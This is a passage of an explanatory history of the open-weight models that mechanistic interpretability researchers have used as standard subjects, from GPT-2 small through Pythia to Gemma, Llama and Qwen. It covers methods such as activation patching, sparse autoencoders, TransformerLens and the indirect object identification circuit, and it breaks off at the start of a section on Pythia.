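# How the standard models of interpretability research changed, from GPT-2 small to Gemma, Llama and Qwen

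## What makes a model a standard research subject

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its output by examining the numbers inside it. It most often studies language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give a probability to every possible next token. Researchers outside the large AI companies have thousands of such models to choose from, but at any given time much of their work uses only a few. For several years they usually chose GPT-2 small, the smallest of a family that OpenAI released in 2019. They then moved to Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, and later to Google's Gemma 2 2B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and Google's Gemma 3. By 2026 they were using a wider range of models, including Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

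A standard subject is a model that tutorials, tools, benchmarks and papers use by default at a given time. The choice matters because nobody knows how far a finding about one model applies to others. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) treat this as the question of universality in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. They point out that if models do not share their internal mechanisms, each new model needs a large separate effort. A field that studies mostly one model may therefore learn more about that model than about language models in general.

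### Why outsiders need open weights

Many of the strongest models are available only through a company's API, which takes in text and returns text. This is enough to test a model's behaviour but not to explain it, because two models can give identical answers through quite different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. To tell these apart, a researcher has to read the network's activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer), change some of them, and see how the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) points out that black-box deployments often don't give this access.

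Open weights are model parameters that anyone may download and run, subject to the model's licence. Researchers can run the model on their own machines, compute every activation and overwrite any of them. A laboratory's staff can do the same with a private model, but outsiders cannot repeat their work, as with OpenAI's interpretability research on GPT-4.

Even with a model's weights, activations are not easy to access, because common implementations keep few of the intermediate results. TransformerLens, an open-source Python library for this kind of research, attaches a hook to every notable activation. A hook is a small function that runs when the computation reaches a given point and can read or replace the activation there.

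### Inside a transformer

The standard subjects are all transformers or close variants of one. A transformer first looks up each token in an embedding table and gets a vector. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The number of entries in it is the model's width, written *d*: 768 in GPT-2 small, 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B. A layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each adds its output to the stream:

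$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and the formula leaves out some normalisation steps. Because each block only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Researchers can therefore study each block's contribution separately.

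An attention block contains several parallel attention heads. Each head compares a query vector at the current position with key vectors at this and earlier positions, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of value vectors to the current position's stream. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions. The MLP works on each position separately. It projects the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back to width *d*. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the logits are converted into probabilities.

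Sources variously list GPT-2 small at 85, 117 or 124 million parameters. Each of its 12 layers has four attention matrices of 768 × 768 entries (counting all heads together) and two MLP matrices of 768 × 3,072. That makes about 7.1 million weights a layer, or 84.9 million in all 12. The embedding table for its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens adds 38.6 million, and a smaller table for token positions adds 0.8 million. With the bias terms, the total is 124.4 million. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) lists GPT-2 small at 85 million, which matches the layers without the embeddings. Its figure for GPT-2 Large, 708 million against OpenAI's 774 million, is also consistent with leaving out the embeddings. The 117 million figure was a miscount in OpenAI's first paper and blog posts. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) gives 124 million, as does the model's page at Hugging Face, the site from which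 most researchers download open weights.

### Patching and circuits

The basic causal experiment is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations. The second run uses "The capital of Poland is", except that at one place, say the output of a single head in layer 9, the researcher puts in the stored value from the French prompt. If the model's preference now swings from Warsaw towards Paris, that head carries information about the country, at least on this prompt. Barez and colleagues write the effect as

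$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{S \leftarrow \tilde h})\big)$$

where *f* is the model, *x* the input, *S* the component under test, $\tilde h$ the replacement value and *M* a score such as the gap between the logits of the two answers. A finer version of the method, path patching, replaces only what one component passes to one other component.

Researchers repeat such tests to look for a circuit, the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. A well-known example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in a toy model in 2021. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. A head in an early layer records at each position which token came before it. At the second B, a later head attends to the position whose record is B, which holds C, and raises the logit of C.

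There was always a practical reason to look for circuits in a small model first, because the search gets harder as models grow. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* counts 158 nodes and 32,491 possible connections in GPT-2 small, against 1,058 nodes and 1,592,881 connections, about 49 times as many, in the smallest Llama 2. Automatic circuit discovery, an early method for automating the search, needs a separate run of the model for every connection it tests. Barez and colleagues describe an alternative that takes less compute, edge attribution patching, which estimates all the connections at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. Because it is a linear approximation, it can miss interactions between components.

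### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Heads and MLPs are large units, but individual neurons are also hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have entries by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This hypothesis motivated the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is central to much of the later history. An SAE is a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large learned set.

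An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The input *h* is an activation vector with *d* entries, and *z* has *m* entries, with *m* usually several times larger than *d*. The function σ sets most of them to zero; in the simplest version it just replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and two bias vectors to make this quantity small, on average, over activations from a large body of text:

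$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises activity in *z*, and λ sets their relative weight. Each entry of *z* is a latent (many sources say "feature"). Each latent has its own column in the decoder matrix, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. The SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* gives an L0 of 121 for the SAE that the interpretability company Goodfire made for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B.

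A trained latent is an unlabeled direction. To find out what it represents, researchers or another language model read the passages that activate it most and write a label. The label is often convincing, but it is still a guess until someone changes the latent's activity and sees the expected change in the model's output.

A transcoder has nearly the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the vector it was given. Because it approximates a step of the computation, researchers can trace influence through it from latent to latent, which makes it useful for studying circuits.

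### Signs that a model has become standard

Tutorials are the easiest evidence to find and perhaps the slowest to change. The main TransformerLens tutorial loads GPT-2 small, and in June 2026 so did the first example in the library's introduction, although TransformerLens by then supported more than 9,000 models. Newcomers may still meet GPT-2 small first even if new results come from other models. Support in a library is also weak evidence that a model is standard when the library can load thousands of others. It is stronger evidence if someone has built something specifically for that model.

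SAEs are specific in this sense, and they cost money. The *GPT2-Small* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs and their latents, lists six releases between December 2023 and July 2024. OpenAI, Apollo Research and the researcher Joseph Bloom all contributed. A model can fairly be called standard when separate groups use their own compute on it within eight months. Written advice can miss shifts in which model is standard. The self-published *Model Selection Guide* names GPT-2 small as the model with the best SAE coverage "as of 2025", and its list omits Gemma 2 2B, for which Google had published a very large set of SAEs in 2024.

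Benchmarks restrict researchers' choice of model more than tutorials do, because anyone who wants to compare a new kind of SAE with published scores has to run it on the model used for those scores. Barez and colleagues say that researchers mainly test methods on models of roughly one or two billion parameters, such as Gemma 2 2B, before scaling up.

A model's share of papers would be the most direct measure of how standard it is. No one has counted this for interpretability, but there is a similar count for a neighbouring area. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on what language models know about syntax, found that 30% of the results in its database concern a single model, Google's BERT of 2018, and that four models account for 62%. The review's explanation is that BERT was available early, performed well as a baseline and suited many questions. Syntax research has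 its own history, so these percentages don't describe work with SAEs, but they do show that researchers were already concentrating on one model before the present tools existed.

Standard models have stayed in use after their successors arrived. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats an earlier study of how models handle a prompt that contradicts a fact they have learned. It ran the original experiments on GPT-2 small (2019) and Pythia 6.9B (2023), then added Llama 3.1 8B (2024). The periods given for each model are therefore approximate, and they overlap.

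### The models side by side

Context length in the table is the number of tokens a model can take in at once. For the Pythia and Gemma 3 families, the ranges run from the smallest member to the largest.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Layers | Width | Context length | Licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | February 2019 | 124M | 12 | 768 | 1,024 | Modified MIT |
| Pythia | April 2023 | 70M to 12B | 6 to 36 | 512 to 5,120 | 2,048 | Apache 2.0 |
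| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | 2.6B | 26 | 2,304 | 8,192 | Gemma Terms of Use |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 128K | Llama 3.1 Community License |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 128K | Llama 3.3 Community License |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 (270M: August 2025) | 270M to 27B | 18 to 62 | 640 to 5,376 | 32K (270M and 1B), 128K (larger) | Gemma Terms of Use |
| Qwen3.5-27B | February 2026 | 27B | 64 | 5,120 | 262,144 | Apache 2.0 |

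The standard research models did not grow steadily in size. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B came out within days of each other, and the smaller Gemma model became the usual one for benchmarks. Some Pythia and Gemma 3 models are no bigger than models researchers could already run on a laptop in 2019.

### Four possible drivers

What makes researchers move from one model to another? There are four candidates, and each leads one to expect something different in the record.

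Tooling means what other people have already built for a model: software that loads it correctly, SAEs and transcoders, labels for their latents, tutorials, and benchmark scores. If tooling is the main reason researchers switch to a model, they should switch after these resources are released, even if the model itself has been available for some time.

A licence sets the terms on which others may use a model's weights, including what they may do with anything they make from them. GPT-2 has a modified MIT licence (Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Medium* page lists it for the next size up from GPT-2 small), and anyone can download the model without asking. TransformerLens users need an access token before they can use Llama or Gemma. A model's licence terms can also apply to SAEs trained on it. For example, Goodfire requires users of its SAE to accept Meta's licence for Llama 3.3. If licences determine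 which models become standard, we would expect researchers to leave a restricted model when a freer one of similar quality appears.

Capability is whether the model can do the task the researcher wants to explain. No one can find the mechanism for a task the model fails at. As a rule of thumb, *Model Selection Guide* suggests a bigger model if the current one gets less than 80% right. If capability drives the choice of model, a new standard model should let researchers study new questions, such as how a model reasons in multiple steps or how a chat-tuned model refuses requests.

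One factor is the memory and computing time needed to run a model and train SAEs on it. The guide lists about 1 GB of memory for GPT-2 small and about 28 GB for Pythia 6.9B, or four bytes per parameter. At that precision, Llama 3.3 70B would need 280 GB. Even at two bytes per parameter it needs 140 GB, more than a single 80 GB graphics card holds. If this is the main factor, researchers should stay with the smallest model that suits their work.

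The four factors affect one another, so it is harder to tell from the history which one mattered than their definitions suggest. A model that takes little compute to run attracts more SAEs because they also take little compute to train, so an apparent effect of tooling may really be an effect of compute. More capable models usually need more compute, so those two factors tend to favor different models. The order of events sometimes helps. If a model's SAEs came before the papers that study it, tooling is the more likely explanation.

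### What a change of subject costs

The price of an SAE depends directly on the width of the model. The encoder matrix has *dm* entries and so has the decoder matrix; the encoder's bias has *m* entries and the decoder's has *d*. Altogether that is

$$2dm + d + m$$

parameters. With 16,384 latents, an SAE for GPT-2 small (*d* = 768) has 25.2 million parameters. The same number of latents on Gemma 2 2B (*d* = 2,304) takes 75.5 million, three times as many, because the width is three times as large.

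An SAE with 65,536 latents for Llama 3.3 70B, which has a width of 8,192, has about 1.07 billion parameters. Goodfire does not state the number of latents on its model page, but it can be checked against the file size. The file is 4.3 GB and uses four bytes per parameter, so it holds about 1.07 billion parameters. Allowing for rounding in the file size, the SAE must have between roughly 64,800 and 66,400 latents, and the only power of two in that range is 65,536.

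All this covers only one site in one layer. SAEs of the same sizes for the residual stream after every layer would have about 300 million parameters in total for GPT-2 small, more than twice as many as the model itself. Gemma 2 2B would need just under 2 billion, and Llama 3.3 70B about 86 billion. The outputs of the attention blocks and MLPs would each need another set of SAEs. Google's SAEs for the attention blocks of Gemma 2 2B alone take up 175 GB in its *gemma-scope-2b-pt-att* repository. The parameter counts also leave out the computation needed to produce the activations by running the model over a large body of text.

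Cross-layer transcoders take even more compute. Each latent can write to the MLP output of its own layer and every later layer, so the number of decoders grows with the square of the depth. For a model of width *d* with *L* layers and *m* latents per layer, Barez and colleagues give the number of parameters, excluding biases, as *dm*(*L*² + 3*L*)/2. With 16,384 latents per layer, that is 1.1 billion for GPT-2 small and 14.2 billion for Gemma 2 2B. They cite about 3,844 hours on Nvidia H100 processors for a set on Gemma 2 9B.

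None of this work carries over to the next model. The most obvious obstacle is size, since an encoder with 768 columns cannot multiply a vector of 2,304 entries. But GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M both have 12 layers and a width of 768, and although an SAE for one would run on the other without an error message, its output would be meaningless. An SAE consists of directions in the residual stream, and nothing in a transformer ties a given concept to a given direction. If you rotated the whole stream and adjusted the matrices around it to match, the model would compute the same thing. There is therefore no reason to expect two separately trained models to represent the same concept in the same direction.

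The same holds to a degree within one model. According to the loading instructions for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* SAEs, the user specifies the model, site, layer and number of latents, since an SAE for one layer is not meant for another. Even at the same site, Barez and colleagues report, often fewer than half of the latents reappear when researchers train an SAE again from a different random starting point. An SAE may still fit a fine-tuned version of its model, because the activations may have changed only a little, but researchers have to test whether it does. For a model from a different family, they have to collect new activations, train new SAEs and write new labels.

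## GPT-2 small, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019. In February it released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the model for harm, such as misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. It planned to release the larger versions in steps, watching what people did with each.

OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May and the 774-million version in August. By then, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the weights was already less effective at keeping the technology scarce. It released the largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November, the same day ADTmag published *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by its partners at Cornell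 University, readers gave text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version, which suggested that the final increase in size would make little difference.

For about three months, GPT-2 small was the only GPT-2 that outsiders could download. Researchers were still choosing it in 2022, when all four sizes had been public for more than two years, and its small size explains this better than its early release. At four bytes per parameter, the weights take up about half a gigabyte, which fits on almost any laptop.

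Researchers could publish altered GPT-2 weights, or anything trained on the model's activations, without asking OpenAI. The model was released under a modified MIT licence. The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. OpenAI's modifications mostly concern the text that GPT-2 generates, and OpenAI asks users to make clear that a model wrote it. Hugging Face's file page for GPT-2 small lists the licence only as "mit".

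Hugging Face also made the model easy to load. Users of its software library can load it with one line of code, using the name "gpt2". That name refers to the smallest version, so anyone who didn't specify a size got GPT-2 small.

### Early studies of the GPT-2 family

In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, published a method called the logit lens. Normally the model converts the residual stream into logits only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion after every layer:

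$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, LN is the model's final normalisation step and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits. The result shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that these intermediate predictions usually moved towards the final one over many layers, and that the input token disappeared from them early.

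The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that the middle layers use the same directions as the last one, which holds better for some models than others. Belrose and colleagues, who published a trained version called the tuned lens in 2023, reported that the original gave poor results on GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's open replication of GPT-2. A researcher who had tried the logit lens only on GPT-2 would have overestimated its reliability.

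Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) moved from reading activations to changing them. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, they gave GPT-2 models of several sizes prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he". To find which parts of the network change these probabilities when "man" replaces "nurse", they ran the original prompt but set a single neuron or attention head to its value from the altered prompt. A small part of the network accounted for most of the effect.

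This is effectively activation patching under another name. Another early version came from Meng, Bau and colleagues, who used it in 2022 to find where GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, stores facts. Researchers had developed several of the field's basic methods on the GPT-2 family before anyone had found a full circuit in it. But they had mostly studied which components matter for a behaviour, and few had tried to explain how those components work together to produce it.

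### The gap left by Anthropic's papers

Anthropic's 2021 paper "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" showed how to take apart attention heads in models with one or two layers, and it described the induction circuit. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic looked for induction heads in many models, some with up to 13 billion parameters. Outsiders could read the methods but could not download those models or use Garcon, the internal tool Anthropic's staff used to inspect them.

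Neel Nanda had worked on that team. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, he writes that after leaving to do independent research he became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". There was good software for training and running models, but very little for examining their internals, so he built a library that he first called EasyTransformer and later TransformerLens. He says Garcon inspired its core features.

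He also trained open stand-ins for some of Anthropic's models. Twelve of them have one to four layers and a width of 512. He trained these on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code, and expected them to be much easier to interpret than larger models. They could have become the standard subject, but finding a circuit in a four-layer model built for study doesn't show whether the same approach would work on a model built for another purpose. GPT-2 small had 12 layers and wrote passable English, and it still took little compute to run.

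### How TransformerLens works

Besides its hooks, TransformerLens has a cache. One command runs the model on a text and stores all the activations. A researcher can then look up, for instance, the attention patterns of all 12 heads in layer 0, which form a 12 × 33 × 33 array for a 33-token text. Storing everything takes a lot of memory on larger models, so the user can choose to store only certain activations and stop the run at a chosen layer.

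In one of the notebook's examples, a hook sets the value vectors of a single layer-0 head to zero. The model's loss on a sentence, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token, rises from 4.00 to 5.45. The experiment takes only a few lines of code and about a second to run, though a result from one head and one sentence is weak evidence about GPT-2 as a whole.

When TransformerLens loads a model it also rewrites some of the weights, in a way that leaves the predictions unchanged. The reason is layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, which GPT-2 applies each time a block reads from the residual stream. Let *h* be the vector at one position, $\bar h$ the mean of its 768 entries and *s* their standard deviation. LayerNorm computes

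$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \bar h}{s} + \beta$$

where γ and β are learned vectors and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This complicates any attempt to read off what a weight matrix does, because the matrix never acts on the stream directly.

Most of the complication is removable. After LayerNorm, GPT-2 always multiplies by a weight matrix *W* and adds a bias *b*, so the library can fold γ and β into those:

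$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(h) + b = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\frac{h - \bar h}{s} + \big(W\beta + b\big)$$

The mean of the residual stream can also be removed. Every block subtracts it before using the stream, so it has no effect, and TransformerLens adjusts each matrix that writes to the stream so that its output has a mean of zero. Only the division by *s* remains. It isn't linear, so it can't be absorbed into the weights, but TransformerLens gives it its own hook. If a researcher holds *s* fixed, every head's direct contribution to a logit is a simple sum.

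GPT-2's design suits this treatment because LayerNorm comes before each block and a matrix always follows it. The model also adds position information only once, at the start of the residual stream, so the blocks have no special machinery for it. Some later models, such as Llama and Gemma, use a variant of LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the mean, so the centring step doesn't apply to them. Nanda wrote the library for "GPT-2 style" models and describes the library's internal architecture as a somewhat adapted GPT-2.

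Folding also exposes a fixed bias on every token in the vocabulary, which roughly reflects how common the token is. In GPT-2 small this bias favours " John" over " Mary" by 1.30 logits, which makes " John" 3.66 times as probable before the prompt has any effect. Researchers who tested only one pair of names could mistake this bias for part of a mechanism.

A start-of-text marker makes an even larger difference. GPT-2 did not have one at the start of every training text, but TransformerLens adds it by default because attention heads tend to attend to the first token when nothing in the text is relevant to their function. On a prompt beginning "Claire and Mary went to the shops", the logit for the correct name is 6.75 higher than for the other name with the marker, and 2.78 higher without it. This prompt is hard because "Claire" splits into two tokens at the start of a text. People who worked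 on GPT-2 small for long enough learned many such details, some of which were useless on other models.

Researchers could easily run the same code on other models. TransformerLens already loaded more than 40 models when Nanda wrote the notebook, including the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo, and he reruns a search for induction heads on a smaller relative of GPT-2 by changing one name in the code. The library could not yet split a model across several graphics cards, so models above about 7 billion parameters were too large for it. Below that limit, neither the software nor the licence required anyone to use GPT-2 small, but researchers kept using it because of a research result.

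### The indirect object identification circuit

In late 2022 a team at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, and UC Berkeley explained how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like this one:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject, and his name occurs twice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They chose it because it is a real feature of English and has a simple solution that a person can write down:

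1. Find all the names in the sentence.
2. Discard any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

"Interpretability in the Wild" used prompts made from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects. It scored GPT-2 small by logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the subject's name. The average over more than 100,000 prompts was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Because the names were random, any bias toward particular names, such as John or Mary, cancels out on average.

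To test a component, the team needed an input with the same sentence structure but no correct answer. They filled the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. They then worked backwards from the output with path patching.

They first patched each head's direct path to the logits at the last position. The logit difference fell sharply for three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, both counted from zero). On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the indirect object. The team suspected that they copy whatever name they attend to, and tested this by passing 1,000 name tokens through the heads' weights. The same name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called these name mover heads.

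By path patching into the name movers' query vectors, the team found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that influence whether the name movers attend to Mary or John. When all four were patched, the name movers attended more to John, the subject (S), so the team called the four S-inhibition heads. A coarser experiment in the TransformerLens notebook agrees with this. Patching the whole residual stream, one layer and position at a time, shows that the information needed for the answer is at the second occurrence of the subject until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the end of the sentence.

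The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the subject's identity ("avoid John") or a pointer to its location ("avoid the fourth word"). The team built prompts that separated these two signals and found that both matter, but location matters more. They traced the location signal to heads that are active at the second "John" and respond to the repetition. Patching these heads' outputs with values from prompts where the first "John" stood elsewhere caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching in values from prompts with a different name in the same place caused less than 8% of it.

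The full circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What the heads do in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and pass on the same position |
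| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry that position to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do the name movers' job if those are knocked out |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

The last two classes were unexpected. When the team knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers guessed that the model learned this redundancy because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They also speculated that the negative heads make the model less confident, which reduces the penalty when it is wrong.

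*Interpretability in the Wild* reports 26 attention heads in its full text but 28 in its abstracts for a 2022 workshop and the ICLR 2023 conference. The count of 28 is probably the earlier one. Both versions group the heads into seven classes.

### Testing the explanation

A plausible explanation of the 26 heads could still be wrong, so Wang and colleagues set three tests. Each involves knocking out heads, which means replacing a head's output with its average over the prompts with three unrelated names. *F*(*M*) is the full model's average logit difference, and *F*(*C*) is the same average when all heads outside the circuit are knocked out.

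A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the model. The model scored 3.56 and the gap |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score.

Completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. If it does, then removing any set of heads *K* should hurt the circuit and the model equally, and this quantity should be small for every *K*:

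$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

There are far too many sets of heads to test them all. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but it reached 3.09 when the team searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. That is 87% of the original logit difference (lower is better). Components outside the 26 heads can therefore perform much of the task, and the team could not say what most of the sets with large gaps had in common.

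The minimality test checks whether each head is needed. For every head, the team found some setting in which removing it changed the score by at least 1% of the original. This is a low threshold, and removing some heads had an effect not much above it.

A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads and the weaker duplicate and induction heads, keeps about half of the 26 heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so a team that checked only faithfulness would have stopped there and missed the backup heads. Faithfulness also compares averages, so a circuit that scores too high on some prompts and too low on others can still pass.

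"Interpretability in the Wild" also used its explanation to predict when GPT-2 small would fail. If the model finds the right name by discarding repeated names, then repeating the right name should confuse it. Adding a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%. These results matched the prediction, though the paper acknowledges that such prompts could have been found by trial and error.

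The explanation also covers only the attention heads. The team let the MLPs, the other half of the network, run as normal. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but the model could no longer do the task when all of them were knocked out.

### Known answers as a reason to stay

In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the 2022 indirect object identification (IOI) circuit "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit" in a real model. According to Bau Lab's page *Circuit Discovery*, most studies before 2022 had looked at particular features or neurons, not the whole path from input to output. Anyone who wanted to build on the IOI result had good reason to use GPT-2 small too, because the code was public and ran on an early version of TransformerLens. The TransformerLens notebook also used IOI as its worked example of patching.

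In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (who also co-wrote the IOI study) asked how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model puts most of its probability on numbers above 32. They found that attention heads bring the start year to the last position, where several late MLPs raise the logits of larger numbers. The greater-than circuit thus included MLPs, which the IOI study had set aside.

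Conmy, who had also worked on the IOI paper, and his colleagues designed an algorithm, ACDC, to automate the search. It starts from the full network and goes through the connections from the output back to the input. It replaces the signal on each connection with its value from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the model's output hardly changes. Testing the algorithm required a task whose circuit was already known, and GPT-2 small had two. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

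McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied how one head from the IOI circuit, the negative name mover 10.7, behaves on ordinary text. They found that when earlier layers favour a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit, which they called copy suppression. They estimate that this accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect in GPT-2 small. The IOI study had seen a special case of this behaviour, and the head's label refers to names only because the IOI prompts are about names.

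These projects needed GPT-2 small because of what people already knew about it, not for its abilities, which were modest even in 2019. If researchers tested a new search method on a model with no known circuits, nobody could tell whether the resulting graph was right. The IOI circuit was a tool in a broad sense, because researchers could check a new method's results against it, but only on GPT-2 small.

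The published circuit was an imperfect standard for scoring search methods. A method loses points for finding a real component that the circuit omits, and the completeness test had shown that such components exist. A method that reproduces the circuit exactly also misses them.

### What happens when the prompts change

The IOI prompts were narrow, with 15 templates that each used two names and repeated one of them. A circuit that explains those prompts might not explain slightly different ones, in which case the field's best-known result would be more about a prompt format than about a model. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on GPT-2 small with two variants of the prompt. DoubleIO repeats the right answer by adding a few words, such as "Mary was happy", to the middle of the prompt. TripleIO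 adds another such sentence, so Mary's name appears three times and John's twice.

The three-step algorithm should fail on both. In DoubleIO both names repeat, so discarding the repeated ones leaves nothing. Yet GPT-2 small still preferred Mary about 89% of the time on DoubleIO. The original circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain, as the average logit differences over 200 prompts of each kind show:

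| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit as a share of model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

A circuit that outperforms its model does not explain it faithfully, and Nainani and colleagues traced the excess performance to the way researchers test circuits. To run a circuit alone, researchers cut every path outside it. On the original prompts, only the second "John" needs a path into the duplicate token heads, so the circuit includes no such path for any other word. On DoubleIO prompts, where "Mary" is also repeated, those heads can therefore detect only the repeated "John", and the circuit gets the right answer because the test has removed the source of confusion. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, where S2 is the second occurrence of the subject. It doesn't happen in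 the intact model, where S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

A second path-patching search, run on the new prompts to find out what the intact model does, found the same 26 heads and no others with a large enough effect to include. The circuit needed only extra connections from the additional occurrences of "Mary", 10 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO, added to the original 110. With these, its score fell to a little under 80% of the model's, so it no longer outperformed the model, but it explained somewhat less than the original circuit does on the original prompts.

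When both names repeat, the model seems to choose partly by word order. The full model's logit difference on DoubleIO was about 2.8 when Mary's name came first and 1.2 when John's did. Head 2.2, one of the previous token heads, favours whichever name comes first, a rule that is not in the three-step algorithm.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, and that circuits in language models may be more flexible than researchers had assumed. The evidence supports this for the heads, which do recognisably similar work on prompts other than those used to find them. It does not support it as well for the algorithm. "Discard the repeated name" was a good summary of what the heads do on the original sentences, but the model was never following it as a rule. Both variants are also similar to the original, with the same two names and the same final clause, so the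 study tests only small changes to the template.

This work also stays within a single model. Wang and colleagues had looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found that only a few heads directly affect the answer in that model too, but some of those heads did not attend to the names at all. They compared their work to biology, where a close study of one model organism can teach researchers about other species. Further work on GPT-2 small could not settle how far that comparison holds for language models.

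## Pythia and the first public sparse autoencoders, 2023 to mid-2024

Researchers could not use GPT-2 to study how circuits form during training, because OpenAI released only the finished models and never published their training data. GPT-2 also came in only four sizes, which made it hard to tell how circuits change as models grow. In April 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models designed for studying the effects of both training and size. A few months later, researchers trained some of the first sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for public language models on two of the smaller Pythia models. But by mid-2024 many of the best-known SAEs were for GPT-2 small.

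### What EleutherAI released

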